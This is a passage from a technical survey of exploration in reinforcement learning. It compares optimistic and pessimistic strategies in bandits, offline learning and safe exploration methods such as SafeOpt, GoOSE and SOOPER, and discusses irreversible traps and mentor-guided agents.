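The true values are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, so main gives a reward of 1, rival gives 1 − ε and probe gives 0. Rival would be better than main only if θ₂ were above 1/c. Playing probe measures θ₂ directly but gives 1 less reward than main on each try. Playing rival gives only ε less than main, but it reveals almost nothing about θ₂ because its reward barely depends on θ₂.

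An optimist plays probe only while θ₂ might be as high as 1, because only then might probe be the best action. If c is 16, it has to determine whether θ₂ is above 1/16, but it stops playing probe long before it can tell, and then has to compare main and rival by playing rival. With ε = 0.0001, the lowest achievable regret grows like 512 log T, while the optimist's grows like nearly 20,000 log T. A small enough ε makes the ratio between them as large as we like.

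Lattimore and Szepesvári show that Thompson sampling, another standard method, fails for the same reason. It draws a model at random, with probabilities that reflect the evidence, and plays the best action for that model. Once probe is very unlikely to be best, the method almost never plays it.

Their own algorithm first tries a few varied actions, estimates how far each action is from the best, and calculates which combination of further tries would identify the best action with the least regret. If later data contradict the estimates, it switches to upper confidence bounds. They prove that the algorithm achieves the lowest possible regret in the long run, but they call it extremely naive. Their results provide little information about short runs. In the worst case over all problems, optimism and Thompson sampling are both close to optimal.

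More practical methods count information as a benefit. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) tests several such methods on a version of this problem with c = 2. The algorithms it proposes had much lower regret than standard optimistic and Thompson-sampling methods, and one did about as well as information-directed sampling, which weighs an action's regret against what the agent would learn from it.

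Optimism also wastes effort when the plausible set is too wide. Suppose the ten-round game had ten more actions that always give 0, but the agent thought each might give 10. An optimistic agent would try each of them once and finish with 0, while a robust agent would still collect 50. In the bandit problem, doubling the width of every interval roughly quadruples the limit on bad tries, from 487 to 1,946 in the earlier example. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that the standard advice is to use the smallest valid confidence set. But if the set is so small that it leaves out the true model, the upper end of the chosen action's interval may be below μ*, and the proof fails at step 2.

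### Optimistic and averaged exploration in a soft robot

In *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration*, Zheng, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) compared optimism with averaging on robots that have to learn how their own flexible bodies move. They trained several neural networks on the same data and measured uncertainty by how much the networks' predictions disagreed. This uncertainty was the robot's reward during exploration, so the reward favored movements whose results were hard to predict. This avoids much of the problem with probe, because the robot is rewarded for collecting information.

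The planners differed in how they handled uncertainty about where a movement would lead. The first used the average prediction. The second sampled plausible predictions and chose the plan that was best on average. The third chose the plan and the plausible prediction that together gave the most uncertainty to explore. Afterwards, each robot used what it had learned to carry out tasks it had not practised.

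On a simulated soft arm, the three planners did about equally well when movement carried no penalty, with the optimistic one slightly ahead. Zheng and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for effort from the exploration reward and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. At moderate penalties, the optimistic planner did as well as before, while the other two did much worse. Those two mostly avoided large movements, which incurred larger penalties and did not look worthwhile on average. The optimistic planner could still find a plausible prediction under which a large movement was worth the penalty. At the highest penalty, it also avoided large movements in some runs, and its average performance fell.

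What the robot is optimistic about also matters. H-UCRL, another method in the study, plans optimistically for the reward of one task, and it collected data mainly along the path to its training target. Its predictions across the arm's whole range had about 14 times the squared error of the optimistic explorer's, and even random movement produced a smaller error. On a physical arm with 20 random targets, the largest error at the tip was 49.4 mm for H-UCRL and 4.7 mm for the optimistic explorer.

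The evidence for optimism over averaging comes only from simulation, because the physical tests did not include the two averaging planners. Zheng and colleagues also set the width of the plausible set by hand, so the theory does not guarantee that the set contained the true dynamics. Their method gives equal weight to all uncertainty, which they admit could waste effort on movements that no task requires.

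### When the data are fixed

An agent often has to learn from existing records and cannot try actions itself. Optimism then loses its main advantage, because no new evidence arrives to correct an overestimate. If the optimist in the ten-round game had to commit to B for all ten rounds, it would get (20,30) under m2 instead of (47,48).

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, show why overestimates are more harmful than underestimates here. Let f(x) be the true value of policy x, g(x) its estimated value, and x* the best policy. An agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate has a regret of at most

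min over x of [ (f(x*) − f(x)) + (f(x) − g(x)) ] + max over x of [ g(x) − f(x) ].

The first part is small if there is at least one good policy that the agent does not badly underestimate, while the second is small only if the agent does not badly overestimate any policy.

Suppose one policy is worth 5 and has enough data that its estimate is correct. Another 100 policies are worth 0 but have little data, so their estimates may be wrong by up to 6 in either direction. At least one of those estimates will probably be above 5, and an agent that picks the highest estimate will then choose a policy worth 0. If the agent first subtracts 6 from each of the 100 uncertain estimates, none of them can be above 0, and it chooses the policy worth 5.

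Buckman and colleagues prove that, to be sure of a good result, an agent that takes its estimates at face value may need data on every policy, while a fully pessimistic agent needs good data on only one good policy. They argue that real tasks usually favour pessimism, because bad policies greatly outnumber good ones and the data cover few policies. However, their bound suggests that the best amount of pessimism is usually between none and the maximum.

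An agent can be pessimistic in two ways. It can penalise policies whose value is uncertain, or policies that differ from the recorded behaviour. The second approach is close to imitation and may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data.

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang made a related case. According to *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021), Jin, Yang and Wang proved that pessimism is minimax optimal if each problem is weighted by the variance that the best policy induces. "Minimax optimal" means that no other method has a better worst case over all problems, apart from a constant or logarithmic factor.

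Without such a weighting, Xiao and colleagues found that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules have similar worst-case regret. They studied bandits where the agent must pick one action using data from a fixed number of tries of each. Each rule scores an action by its observed average plus α/√n, where n is the number of times that action was tried. The rule is optimistic if α is positive, pessimistic if it is negative, and neutral if it is zero. For any α within the usual confidence limits, the worst-case regret is at most a constant times √(log(k/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the number of tries of the least-tried action. No method can beat 1/√n_min by more than a constant factor, so all three rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. In the worst problems, the right choice depends on the action with the least data, and changing how actions are scored cannot make up for that lack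 of data.

The rules still do well on different problems:

| Rule | Does well when |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | some good action has plenty of data |
| Optimistic | every action worse than some good one has plenty of data |
| Neutral | some good action and every action worse than it have plenty of data |

The pessimistic condition is easier to meet when there are many actions. Suppose 5 of 10 actions have plenty of data and every set of 5 is equally likely. Xiao and colleagues' result then implies that pessimism has a better regret bound than optimism with probability at least 251/252. With two actions, one of which has plenty of data, the guaranteed probability is only 1/2. These figures compare bounds, not actual regret, but simulations showed the same pattern.

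The proof for the pessimistic rule resembles step 3 of the bandit proof. The pessimist's shortfall is at most the width of the *best* action's interval, while the optimist's is at most the width of the *chosen* action's. An agent that keeps acting can narrow the interval of whatever it chooses, which tightens the bound on the optimist's shortfall. With fixed data neither interval changes, and the pessimist does well if the data already cover the best action.

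Xiao and colleagues also prove that no method comes close to the best possible result on every fixed-data problem. To justify pessimism, they divide the regret on each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best action's value. By this measure, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the optimistic and neutral rules are not. The division discounts regret when there is little data on the best action, which is when pessimism does badly. This discount seems reasonable for records left by competent people, who will have used good actions often, but less so for records that consist mostly of failures, where an untried action may be the best choice.

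Recent work still uses worst-case planning for fixed data. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also trains several neural networks on the same data, as in the soft-robot study, but plans with the prediction that gives the lowest value. The paper tests this method on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data that includes simulated walking and hopping robots. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. On expert data from a one-legged hopper, the method scored 114.8, the highest of the eight methods compared. On expert data from a two-legged runner, it scored 90.7, while four of the others scored above 95.

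Lin and colleagues cite evidence that cautious methods can give up performance even where data is plentiful. They also warn that rectangular plausible sets can be too conservative in large problems.

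## Safety under every model, gain under some model

In the ten-round game, the existential agent starts with B, which gives (2,3) if m2 is true. That is a small loss in exchange for information when both objectives are ordinary rewards, but it may be unacceptable when the second objective measures safety, such as how far a drone stays from a wall. In that case, the agent can keep only the actions that meet a safety limit under every plausible model, then choose the one with the best value on the first objective under some plausible model.

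Suppose the second objective must be at least 4 in every round. B gives 3 under m2 and D gives 3 under m3, so the agent excludes both. A gives 5 on the first objective under every model, while C gives 6 under m1, so the agent plays C. One trial of C reveals the true model, as a trial of B would. The agent then plays the best action for that model. If the model is m1, the best action is B, which the agent now knows is safe.

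| True model | A every time | C once, then the best safe action | B once, then the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | (50,50) | (87,76) | (90,80) |
| m2 | (50,50) | (49,51) | (47,48) |
| m3 | (50,50) | (50,60) | (49,58) |

With the safety limit, the agent gets 3 less on the first objective under m1 than it would by starting with B, and no less under the other two models.

A stricter limit can prevent learning. If the second objective must be at least 5, C fails too, because it gives 4 under m1. Only A remains, and because A gives the same outcome under every model, playing it doesn't reveal which model is true. The agent therefore plays A forever, even if m1 is true and B is safe and much better.

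The mixed rule can also fail to learn which actions are safe when a safe experiment is available. If the limit stays at 4 but A is worth 6.5 on the first objective, A beats C's best case of 6, so the agent plays A in every round and never finds out whether B is safe. Under m1, trying C once would lose 0.5 but show that B is safe, and playing B would then gain 2.5 in each of the other nine rounds. An unrestricted optimist cannot make this mistake, because it would compare A with B's best case of 9. A safe agent therefore also needs to consider whether trying an action might show that other actions are safe.

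### Growing the safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) builds that second reason into an algorithm called SafeOpt. An unknown function f gives the value of each action x, and each trial returns f(x) plus noise. The agent tries to make f(x) large, but f(x) must never fall below a threshold h, so f measures both reward and safety. The agent starts with a small "seed" set of actions known to be safe and a known limit L on the slope of f, which means that the values of two actions at distance d differ by at most L × d.

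A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the value of an untried action from the results of similar ones. It supplies a mean and a standard deviation for each action. Each round then has five steps.

1. For each action, the agent computes an interval, the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and keeps only the part that lies inside all the earlier intervals. Call its ends l(x) and u(x).
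2. An action x′ joins the *safe set* if some action x already in the set has l(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. A safe action is a *possible maximiser* if its upper end u(x) is at least as high as the highest lower end in the safe set.
4. A safe action is an *expander* if u(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ outside the safe set.
5. The agent tries the possible maximiser or expander with the widest interval.

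Step 2 uses the lower ends of the intervals, so any action it classifies as safe is safe under every plausible f. Steps 3 and 4 use the upper ends. A possible maximiser may be the best safe action under some plausible f, and an expander would enlarge the safe set if its value were as high as the data allow.

Suppose the actions are positions 0, 1, 2 and so on along a line, L is 1 per position and the safety threshold is 2. The interval for position 0 is 3.5 to 4.5. Position 1 is safe because it must be worth at least 2.5, but position 2 might be worth only 1.5. Suppose also that the interval for position 1 is 2.5 to 5.5. Positions 0 and 1 are both possible maximisers and both expanders, so the agent tries position 1, which has the wider interval. If repeated trials narrow that interval to 4.6 to 5.4, positions 2 and 3 become safe, since they must be worth at least 3.6 and 2.6. Position 0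 is then no longer worth trying, because its maximum of 4.5 is below position 1's minimum and trying it could not show that any more positions are safe.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the agent eventually finds an action within ε of the best one it can reach safely. The reachable set starts as the seed. Each step adds every action that the slope limit would let the agent certify as safe if it knew f to within ε across the current set, and the steps repeat until the set stops growing. No algorithm that learns f only to within ε can certify anything outside this set. The number of trials in the guarantee grows with the size of the reachable set and with 1/ε².

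Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule, Safe-UCB, which picks the safe action with the highest upper confidence bound. This is the mixed rule without expanders. On 100 random functions, each with 100 starting points, SafeOpt ended closer to the best reachable value on average than Safe-UCB. Safe-UCB sometimes failed to explore poor actions just above the threshold and got stuck at a local optimum. An ordinary optimistic rule with no safety limit found better values than either, but some of its trials were unsafe.

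The same pattern appeared in recorded data on electrical spinal cord stimulation in injured rats, where bad electrode settings are often painful. The unrestricted rule soon chose settings below the threshold, while the two safe rules explored a large part of the reachable set. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB had very similar average results in this test, so expanders do not always make much difference.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains why an agent needs both to seek the best action and to explore. If it only seeks the best action, it expands the safe set while the optimum might lie near the edge, then searches the interior, even if a better region lies beyond the edge. An agent that only explores keeps measuring the edge ever more precisely before it searches the interior.

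Reward and safety are often separate quantities, and there may be several safety limits. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to this case. The algorithm adds an action to the safe set when, for each constraint, the lower bound at some action already in the set is high enough to certify that the new action satisfies the constraint. The action used for this may differ between constraints.

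### Exploring only where the goal requires it

SafeOpt can waste trials on the edge of the safe set when the best action lies well inside it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE, a method that first picks an action and then checks whether it is safe. The action can come from any learning algorithm that ignores safety, such as an upper-confidence-bound rule. If the action is in the safe set, the agent tries it. Otherwise, the agent runs safe trials nearby until it can either certify the action or rule it out. If it rules the action out, the algorithm suggests another.

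GoOSE keeps two sets of actions. The pessimistic set contains the actions that the lower bounds certify as safe, and the agent only acts within this set. The optimistic set contains every action that the agent could still certify if the upper bounds, less a tolerance ε, were correct. Suggestions must come from the optimistic set, so the agent uses no trials on an action that it could not certify under any plausible safety function.

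Both sets account for routes as well as single actions. A rover may be safe on a ledge but have no safe way off it, so GoOSE admits a state only if the agent can safely reach it and safely return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) introduced an earlier method, SafeMDP, with the same condition.

Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE on maps made from measurements of the surface of Mars. A simulated rover had to find a safe path to a target without knowing in advance which slopes were too steep. Over 64 combinations of map, start and target, GoOSE needed 30 per cent as many samples as SafeMDP to find a first path, and a third method, SEO, needed 38 per cent. SEO's exploration cost, which measures travel, was under 1 per cent of SafeMDP's, compared with 13 per cent for GoOSE, but SEO cannot guarantee that it will find a path if one exists.

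GoOSE has the same worst-case guarantee as full exploration because the learning algorithm might suggest everything. How much exploration GoOSE avoids depends on how good the algorithm's suggestions are.

### When the agent cannot choose where it ends up

SafeOpt and GoOSE let the agent choose exactly where to take each measurement. A drone with unknown dynamics cannot do that, because the controls it plans may take it somewhere else. It also cannot return to the start after every trial. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) addresses both difficulties.

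A model is now a function f that gives the next state, apart from bounded noise, for each current state and control. The plausible set F contains every f that fits the confidence intervals, and f* is the true one. A policy covers the next H steps. It is safe under f if it keeps the states and controls within their limits for any allowed noise and ends in a region that the agent already knows to be safe. This gives three sets of policies:

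- the *pessimistic set*, which contains the policies that are safe for all dynamics f in F;
- the *true set*, which contains the policies that are safe under f*;
- the *optimistic set*, which contains the policies for which there exists a dynamics f in F that makes them safe.

As long as F contains f*, the true set lies between the other two. A policy that is safe under every f in F is safe under f*, and a policy that is safe under f* is safe under at least one f in F. (Prajapat and colleagues require a margin of ε from every limit in the optimistic set, and in the true set that their guarantee uses, because no agent can learn the dynamics exactly in finite time.)

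The four-action example has the same structure. With a limit of 4 on the second objective, the pessimistic set is {A, C}, and the optimistic set contains all four actions. The true set is all four under m1, {A, C, D} under m2 and {A, B, C} under m3. The agent cannot tell which of these is the true set, but it can choose from {A, C}. Once it has learned the model by taking C, the pessimistic, optimistic and true sets are the same.

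Every plan the agent carries out is informative. At each stage, the agent looks for a policy in the pessimistic set that, under at least one plausible f, would pass through a state where the dynamics are still very uncertain. It then runs that policy on the real system. If the real path stays close to the planned one, the agent takes a measurement near the uncertain state. If the real path departs from the plan, the agent must have passed through some other state where its knowledge was poor, and it has taken a measurement there instead.

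To make the argument exact, let w be the width of the confidence interval for the next state, so that two plausible dynamics disagree by at most w. Let L bound how fast the next state changes with the current one, and let L_w bound how fast w changes with it. We ignore noise for now.

1. Suppose every state on the real path has w below some level c.
2. If the planned and real states are a distance d apart at some step, then w at the planned state is below c + L_w × d.
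3. One step later, the distance is below c + (L + L_w) × d, because the two dynamics may disagree and also start from different states.
4. The distance starts at zero, so with q = L + L_w it stays below c × (1 + q + q² + …), with one term for each step so far.
5. By step 2, w at every planned state is therefore below c + L_w × c × (1 + q + q² + …).

If the plan passes through a state where w is at least this last number, the first assumption must be false, and the real path includes a measurement with w of at least c. If there is noise, its bound is added to c inside the sum.

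The target uncertainty can become very large for long plans. With L = 1, L_w = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the agent must aim for an uncertainty of about 0.34 with a three-step plan and about 5.8 with a ten-step plan. If it plans ten steps and finds no uncertainty that large, it will stop, although smaller uncertainties may remain. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends exponentially on the length of the plan when L is above 1.

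**The finite-time guarantee.** Each stage produces at least one measurement where the uncertainty is at least c. Such measurements cannot go on forever, because each one reduces the uncertainty. If β_n sets the width of the intervals after n stages and γ_n is the most information that n stages can yield, the number of stages is at most the largest n for which

n / (β_n × γ_n) ≤ C / c²,

where C depends on the noise and the length of the plan. The bound is finite if β_n × γ_n grows more slowly than n, as it does for the usual Gaussian processes on a bounded region. If that product hardly grows, halving c roughly quadruples the number of stages.

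Exploration ends when no pessimistic policy could reach a sufficiently uncertain state under any plausible dynamics. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent has been safe throughout. The pessimistic set then contains every policy in the true set that is connected to it, meaning the agent could reach that policy through a continuous series of safe policies. The agent may first need a few extra steps to move to the policy's starting state.

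**Learning while performing the task.** Learning all of this takes longer than most tasks require, so Prajapat and colleagues also propose SageDynX, which learns only what affects the reward. It repeatedly solves two problems. The first finds the highest reward over all plausible dynamics and all policies in the optimistic set, which is an upper limit on what the agent could achieve. The second finds the highest reward the agent can guarantee with a policy in the pessimistic set. When the two are close enough, further learning would not improve its reward by much, so the agent stops exploring. Until then, it keeps a safe way back to the known region but does not have to use it. The final policy's reward over a single plan of H steps is within a constant times ε of the best connected policy's reward.

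The experiments simulate a drone that must follow a heart-shaped path through aerodynamic disturbances and a car that must follow a racing line without leaving the track. Prajapat and colleagues compared SageDynX with an agent that never learns and with a two-stage agent, which explores for the first 500 steps with the drone or 1,000 with the car before trying to perform well. They measured regret by the distance from an agent that knew the dynamics. Over ten random seeds, SageDynX's cumulative regret was about a tenth of the others' in both tasks. Planning one sequence of controls for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use.

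The implementation reaches that speed by searching only simple policies and using a finite number of sampled dynamics to enclose the paths the system might take. The results support exploring with the task in mind rather than exploring first. They are weaker evidence for safety on a physical car, where the true dynamics may not resemble any function that is likely under the Gaussian process.

### Optimistic rewards with pessimistic costs

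Gaussian processes become expensive when the agent has to learn from camera images. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, use neural networks instead and put the mixed rule into a single problem. Their algorithm, LAMBDA, looks for a policy that maximises

the highest expected reward under any plausible model,

provided that

the highest expected cost under any plausible model is at most d.

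Cost here counts unsafe events, such as hitting an obstacle. LAMBDA estimates both maxima by sampling five models, predicting what the policy would do in each, and taking the highest reward and the highest cost. These may come from different models, so the policy's score can combine a reward and a cost that cannot occur together. This mismatch matters less than it did for the proton beam, because the cost limit has to hold whichever model gives the highest reward.

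Five sampled models are a rough substitute for every possible model. If models with 10 per cent of the total probability predict an accident, a sample of five will include none of them 59 per cent of the time.

Yarden As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The reward column in the table shows LAMBDA's reward divided by that of a standard algorithm with no safety limit.

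| Task | Relative reward | Cost per episode after training | Cost per 1,000 steps during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach goals | 1.08 | 11.2 | 34 |
| Same, with more obstacles | 0.90 | 9.1 | 43 |
| Car, reach goals | 1.28 | 23.1 | 36 |
| Simple robot, push a box | 0.20 | 21.4 | 17 |
| Simple robot, press buttons | 0.29 | 21.7 | 38 |
| Walking robot, reach goals | 5.40 | 11.4 | 46 |

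After training, LAMBDA was the only one of the four safety-constrained algorithms to meet the limit in all six tasks. Its average relative reward was 1.53, compared with 0.70 for CPO, the best of the others. That lead came from the walking robot. On the other five tasks, CPO averaged 0.98 and LAMBDA 0.75, although CPO broke the limit in every task. LAMBDA did badly at pushing the box because the box hid the goal from the camera, and it succeeded when the box was partly transparent.

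A more serious limitation is that the average cost during training, shown in the last column, was above 25 in five of the six tasks. LAMBDA learns a safe policy, but it has accidents while learning it. The paper leaves safety during training as an open question.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present SOOPER, an algorithm for agents that already have a cautious policy, perhaps from a simulator or recorded data. The agent explores with a new policy. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total would reach the budget, the agent follows the cautious policy instead.

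Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6, ignoring discounting. If an action and the cautious policy after it would add at most 3, the total could reach only 9, so the agent may take the action. If they could add up to 5, the total could reach 11, so the agent falls back to the cautious policy.

The new policy trains in a simulation based on what the agent has learned so far. When the agent would have to fall back on the cautious policy, the simulated episode ends with a reward equal to a low estimate of what that policy would earn from there. Training therefore favors avoiding the fallback whenever the new policy can safely do better.

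SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which helps keep the agent from getting stuck. In the altered example, where A is worth 6.5, C is worth 5 on average over the three models. A bonus of more than 1.5 for the uncertainty about C would lead the agent to try C and find out whether B is safe. SafeOpt reaches the same result by treating expanders separately, whereas SOOPER needs a bonus of the right size.

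Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that the cumulative regret over N episodes is at most a multiple of √N, times a factor that depends on how much there is to learn. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only the final policy and allowed arbitrarily poor performance during exploration.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had trained on. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five and did at least as well as any other method that stayed within it. They then trained it on a real remote-controlled car, which had to get past three tyres to reach a target. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and met the cost limit throughout training.

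The safety limit in both LAMBDA and SOOPER applies to expected cost, so a single episode can exceed it. Prajapat and colleagues' limits apply to every step. An expected-cost limit may be adequate for a robot that sometimes bumps into a cone, but it would be poor for keeping a drone away from people.

### Safe starts and unreachable regions

All the methods that guarantee safety during learning need a safe starting point. SafeOpt needs an initial set of actions known to be safe, the method of Prajapat and colleagues needs a region where the agent can stay indefinitely under every plausible dynamics, and SOOPER needs a cautious policy. Without such a starting point, even the first action could break the limit, so the agent would need other protections.

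The starting point also determines where the agent can go. On the line with a threshold of 2, suppose the value drops below 2 between positions 5 and 7 and then rises to 10 at position 15. An agent that starts at position 0 will never reach position 15, however much data it collects. To certify a position beyond the gap using the slope limit, it would also have to certify every position in the gap, and those are unsafe. *BOATS* (2024), which applies SafeOpt to the control of thermoacoustic systems, notes this problem, and Prajapat and colleagues limit their guarantee to connected policies for the same reason.

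One remedy is to start again from another safe action on the far side of the gap, if one is already known. Another is to use models that make stronger assumptions about how actions are related, though these are easier to get wrong. A slope limit relates an action only to its neighbours. In the four-action example, each model fixes the outcomes of all four actions together, so a trial of C certifies B under m1 without intermediate actions.

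### When the confidence bounds are wrong

If the confidence intervals are too narrow, an optimist may miss the best action and a safe explorer may take a dangerous one. But Sui and colleagues point out that very wide intervals slow the algorithm down considerably.

The intervals in SafeOpt extend √β standard deviations on either side of the mean, where the proof uses

β = 2B + 300 × γ × log³(t/δ).

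B limits how irregular the unknown function can be, γ is the most information that t trials can provide, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. With B = 1, γ = 5, t = 100 and δ = 0.01, the interval extends about 1,083 standard deviations each way, so hardly any action would pass a test based on it.

Turchetta and colleagues use a newer formula in their proof, B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)), where σ measures the noise. With σ = 0.1 and the other values unchanged, it gives about 2.3 standard deviations. In their experiments they use 3 instead, which they say ensures safety in practice and allows faster exploration. That is more than enough if B is 1, but if B is 10 the formula gives 11.3, and the guarantee no longer holds for an agent that uses 3. Suppose an action has a predicted value of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the safety threshold is 2. With a multiplier of 3, the lower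 bound is 2.1, so the agent tries the action. With a multiplier of 11.3, the lower bound is about −0.4, so the agent must avoid it.

The proofs assume that the agent knows B, but B is a property of the unknown function. The agent cannot conclude from a few smooth results that the function is smooth everywhere.

The slope limit is just as hard to know. If the true limit on the line were 1.5 per position instead of 1, a lower bound of 4.6 at position 1 would mean that position 3 could be worth as little as 1.6, yet the agent would already have declared position 3 safe. Turchetta and colleagues avoid the slope limit in their experiments and certify an action when its own interval lies above the threshold. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) did the same earlier when tuning a flying robot's controller. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian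 Processes* also works directly from the Gaussian process, so it needs no slope limit or grid of actions. These changes make the methods easier to use, but safety then depends entirely on the statistical model.

The opposite repair uses the slope limit and leaves the Gaussian process out of the safety test. If a trial at x returns y and the noise is never larger than η, then f(x) is at least y − η, and any action x′ with

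y − η − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

is safe. On the line, a result of 5 at position 1 with noise of at most 0.2 certifies every position within a distance of 2.8. The Gaussian process can still choose which safe action to try next, where a mistake costs only time. This test does not require B, but it does require reliable limits on the slope and the noise, which an engineer may be able to get from the physics of the system.

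Data can reveal some errors. SafeOpt intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones. If the intersection is empty, at least one interval was wrong, and the agent should stop and widen them. Wendl and colleagues suggest recalibration, which compares a model's predicted uncertainty with its actual errors and adjusts the intervals to match. Both checks use data from places the agent has already visited, so they are less informative about the places it is about to enter. Neither helps much if the true model is outside the plausible set in a way that past data do not show.

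A margin in the safety limit gives some protection whatever the cause of the model's error. The Mars rover in Turchetta and colleagues' tests can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25. If the model underestimates a slope by less than 5 degrees, the rover can still climb any slope that the limit allows. But the margin also rules out every route with a slope between 25 and 30 degrees, even if that route is the only way to the target.

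## When a mistake cannot be undone

In the ten-round game, an agent that tries B once under m2 gets 3 less on the first objective than it would from A, and it can go back to A in the next round. Suppose instead that playing B under m2 gives (2,3) and every later round gives nothing, whatever the agent does. If m2 is true, an agent that starts with B finishes with (2,3), while one that always plays A finishes with (50,50).

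A longer game also has a different effect when the agent cannot recover. If m1 has probability p and m2 is the only alternative, trying B gives a higher expected total on the first objective when 40p exceeds 48(1 − p), or when p is above about 0.55. The threshold was 0.07 when the agent could recover. Extra rounds now increase the loss as well as the gain, and the threshold rises towards 5/9 as the game gets longer.

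The agent can still learn the model safely by trying C first, as it did under the safety limit. The problem is harder when the agent knows of no harmless experiment.

### Traps

A *trap* is a set of states that the agent can never leave. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

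Suppose the two rewards are 1 and 0, and the agent picks the first action with probability q. Over T rounds, its expected regret is (1 − q)T if the first action is the good one and qT if it is the bad one. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so no rule can make regret grow more slowly than T in both cases.

Most regret bounds rely on assumptions that rule out irreversible mistakes. The bound for UCRL2 requires a finite diameter, which means the agent can always return to a state it has left. Other bounds assume that someone periodically returns the agent to its starting state. A third approach compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. An agent in Hell meets that standard whatever it does, because every action there is equally bad.

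### Why thorough exploration ends in destruction

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that even this lenient standard is dangerous. They call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value available from its current position tends to zero with probability 1.

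They also assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning no course of action leads to near-maximum reward forever. Under these conditions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some policy would have at least a fixed chance of causing the event within a fixed number of steps, and inaccessible otherwise.

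The proof depends on what the agent cannot rule out:

1. Suppose the agent tries a course of action a few times in some recurring situation and then never again.
2. Another computable environment matches the true one so far, but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try.
3. The evidence is the same in both environments, so the agent behaves the same way in both and never makes that try. In the second environment it therefore stays well below the best available value, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.
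4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try everything infinitely often. If a course of action has at least a probability ε of causing the event each time, the chance that the event has not happened after n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero.

If the event is the agent's destruction and ε = 0.001, the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 tries. The only other possibility is that destruction becomes inaccessible, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They compare this to a psychiatric hospital taking away patients' pens, because someone with no means of self-destruction has also lost many ordinary abilities.

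A similar result holds for agents that approach optimality only on average over time. Neither result specifies when this happens, so an agent might do useful work for a long time first. Both depend on requiring the agent to do well in every computable environment, including contrived ones where a reward appears on the thousandth attempt.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up that requirement. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that action 1 will always give 0, and its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying action 1 and returning to action 0 if it fails has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if action 1 still gives 0 at step 100, the probability that it always will is 102/103,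 and another try has an expected value of at most about 0.455. An agent that maximises expected value should then stop exploring, although it will miss the higher reward if action 1 starts giving 1 at step 150.

A pure optimist would never stop trying action 1, because after every failure some model remains under which the action gives a reward from the next step onwards. If action 1 never gives a reward, the optimist receives nothing. The earlier limit of N − 1 disappointments doesn't apply here because there are infinitely many models.

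### A pessimist with a mentor

Another way to avoid such mistakes is to let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a mentor with worst-case choice. Their agent starts with a probability for each model on a countable list and for each policy the mentor might have, and updates both by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

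1. It ranks the models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a chosen share β.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected return among those models. Call this return Y, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It draws one model and one mentor policy at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the return X of that mentor policy under that model.
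4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example between 0 and 2. If X exceeds Y + Z, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

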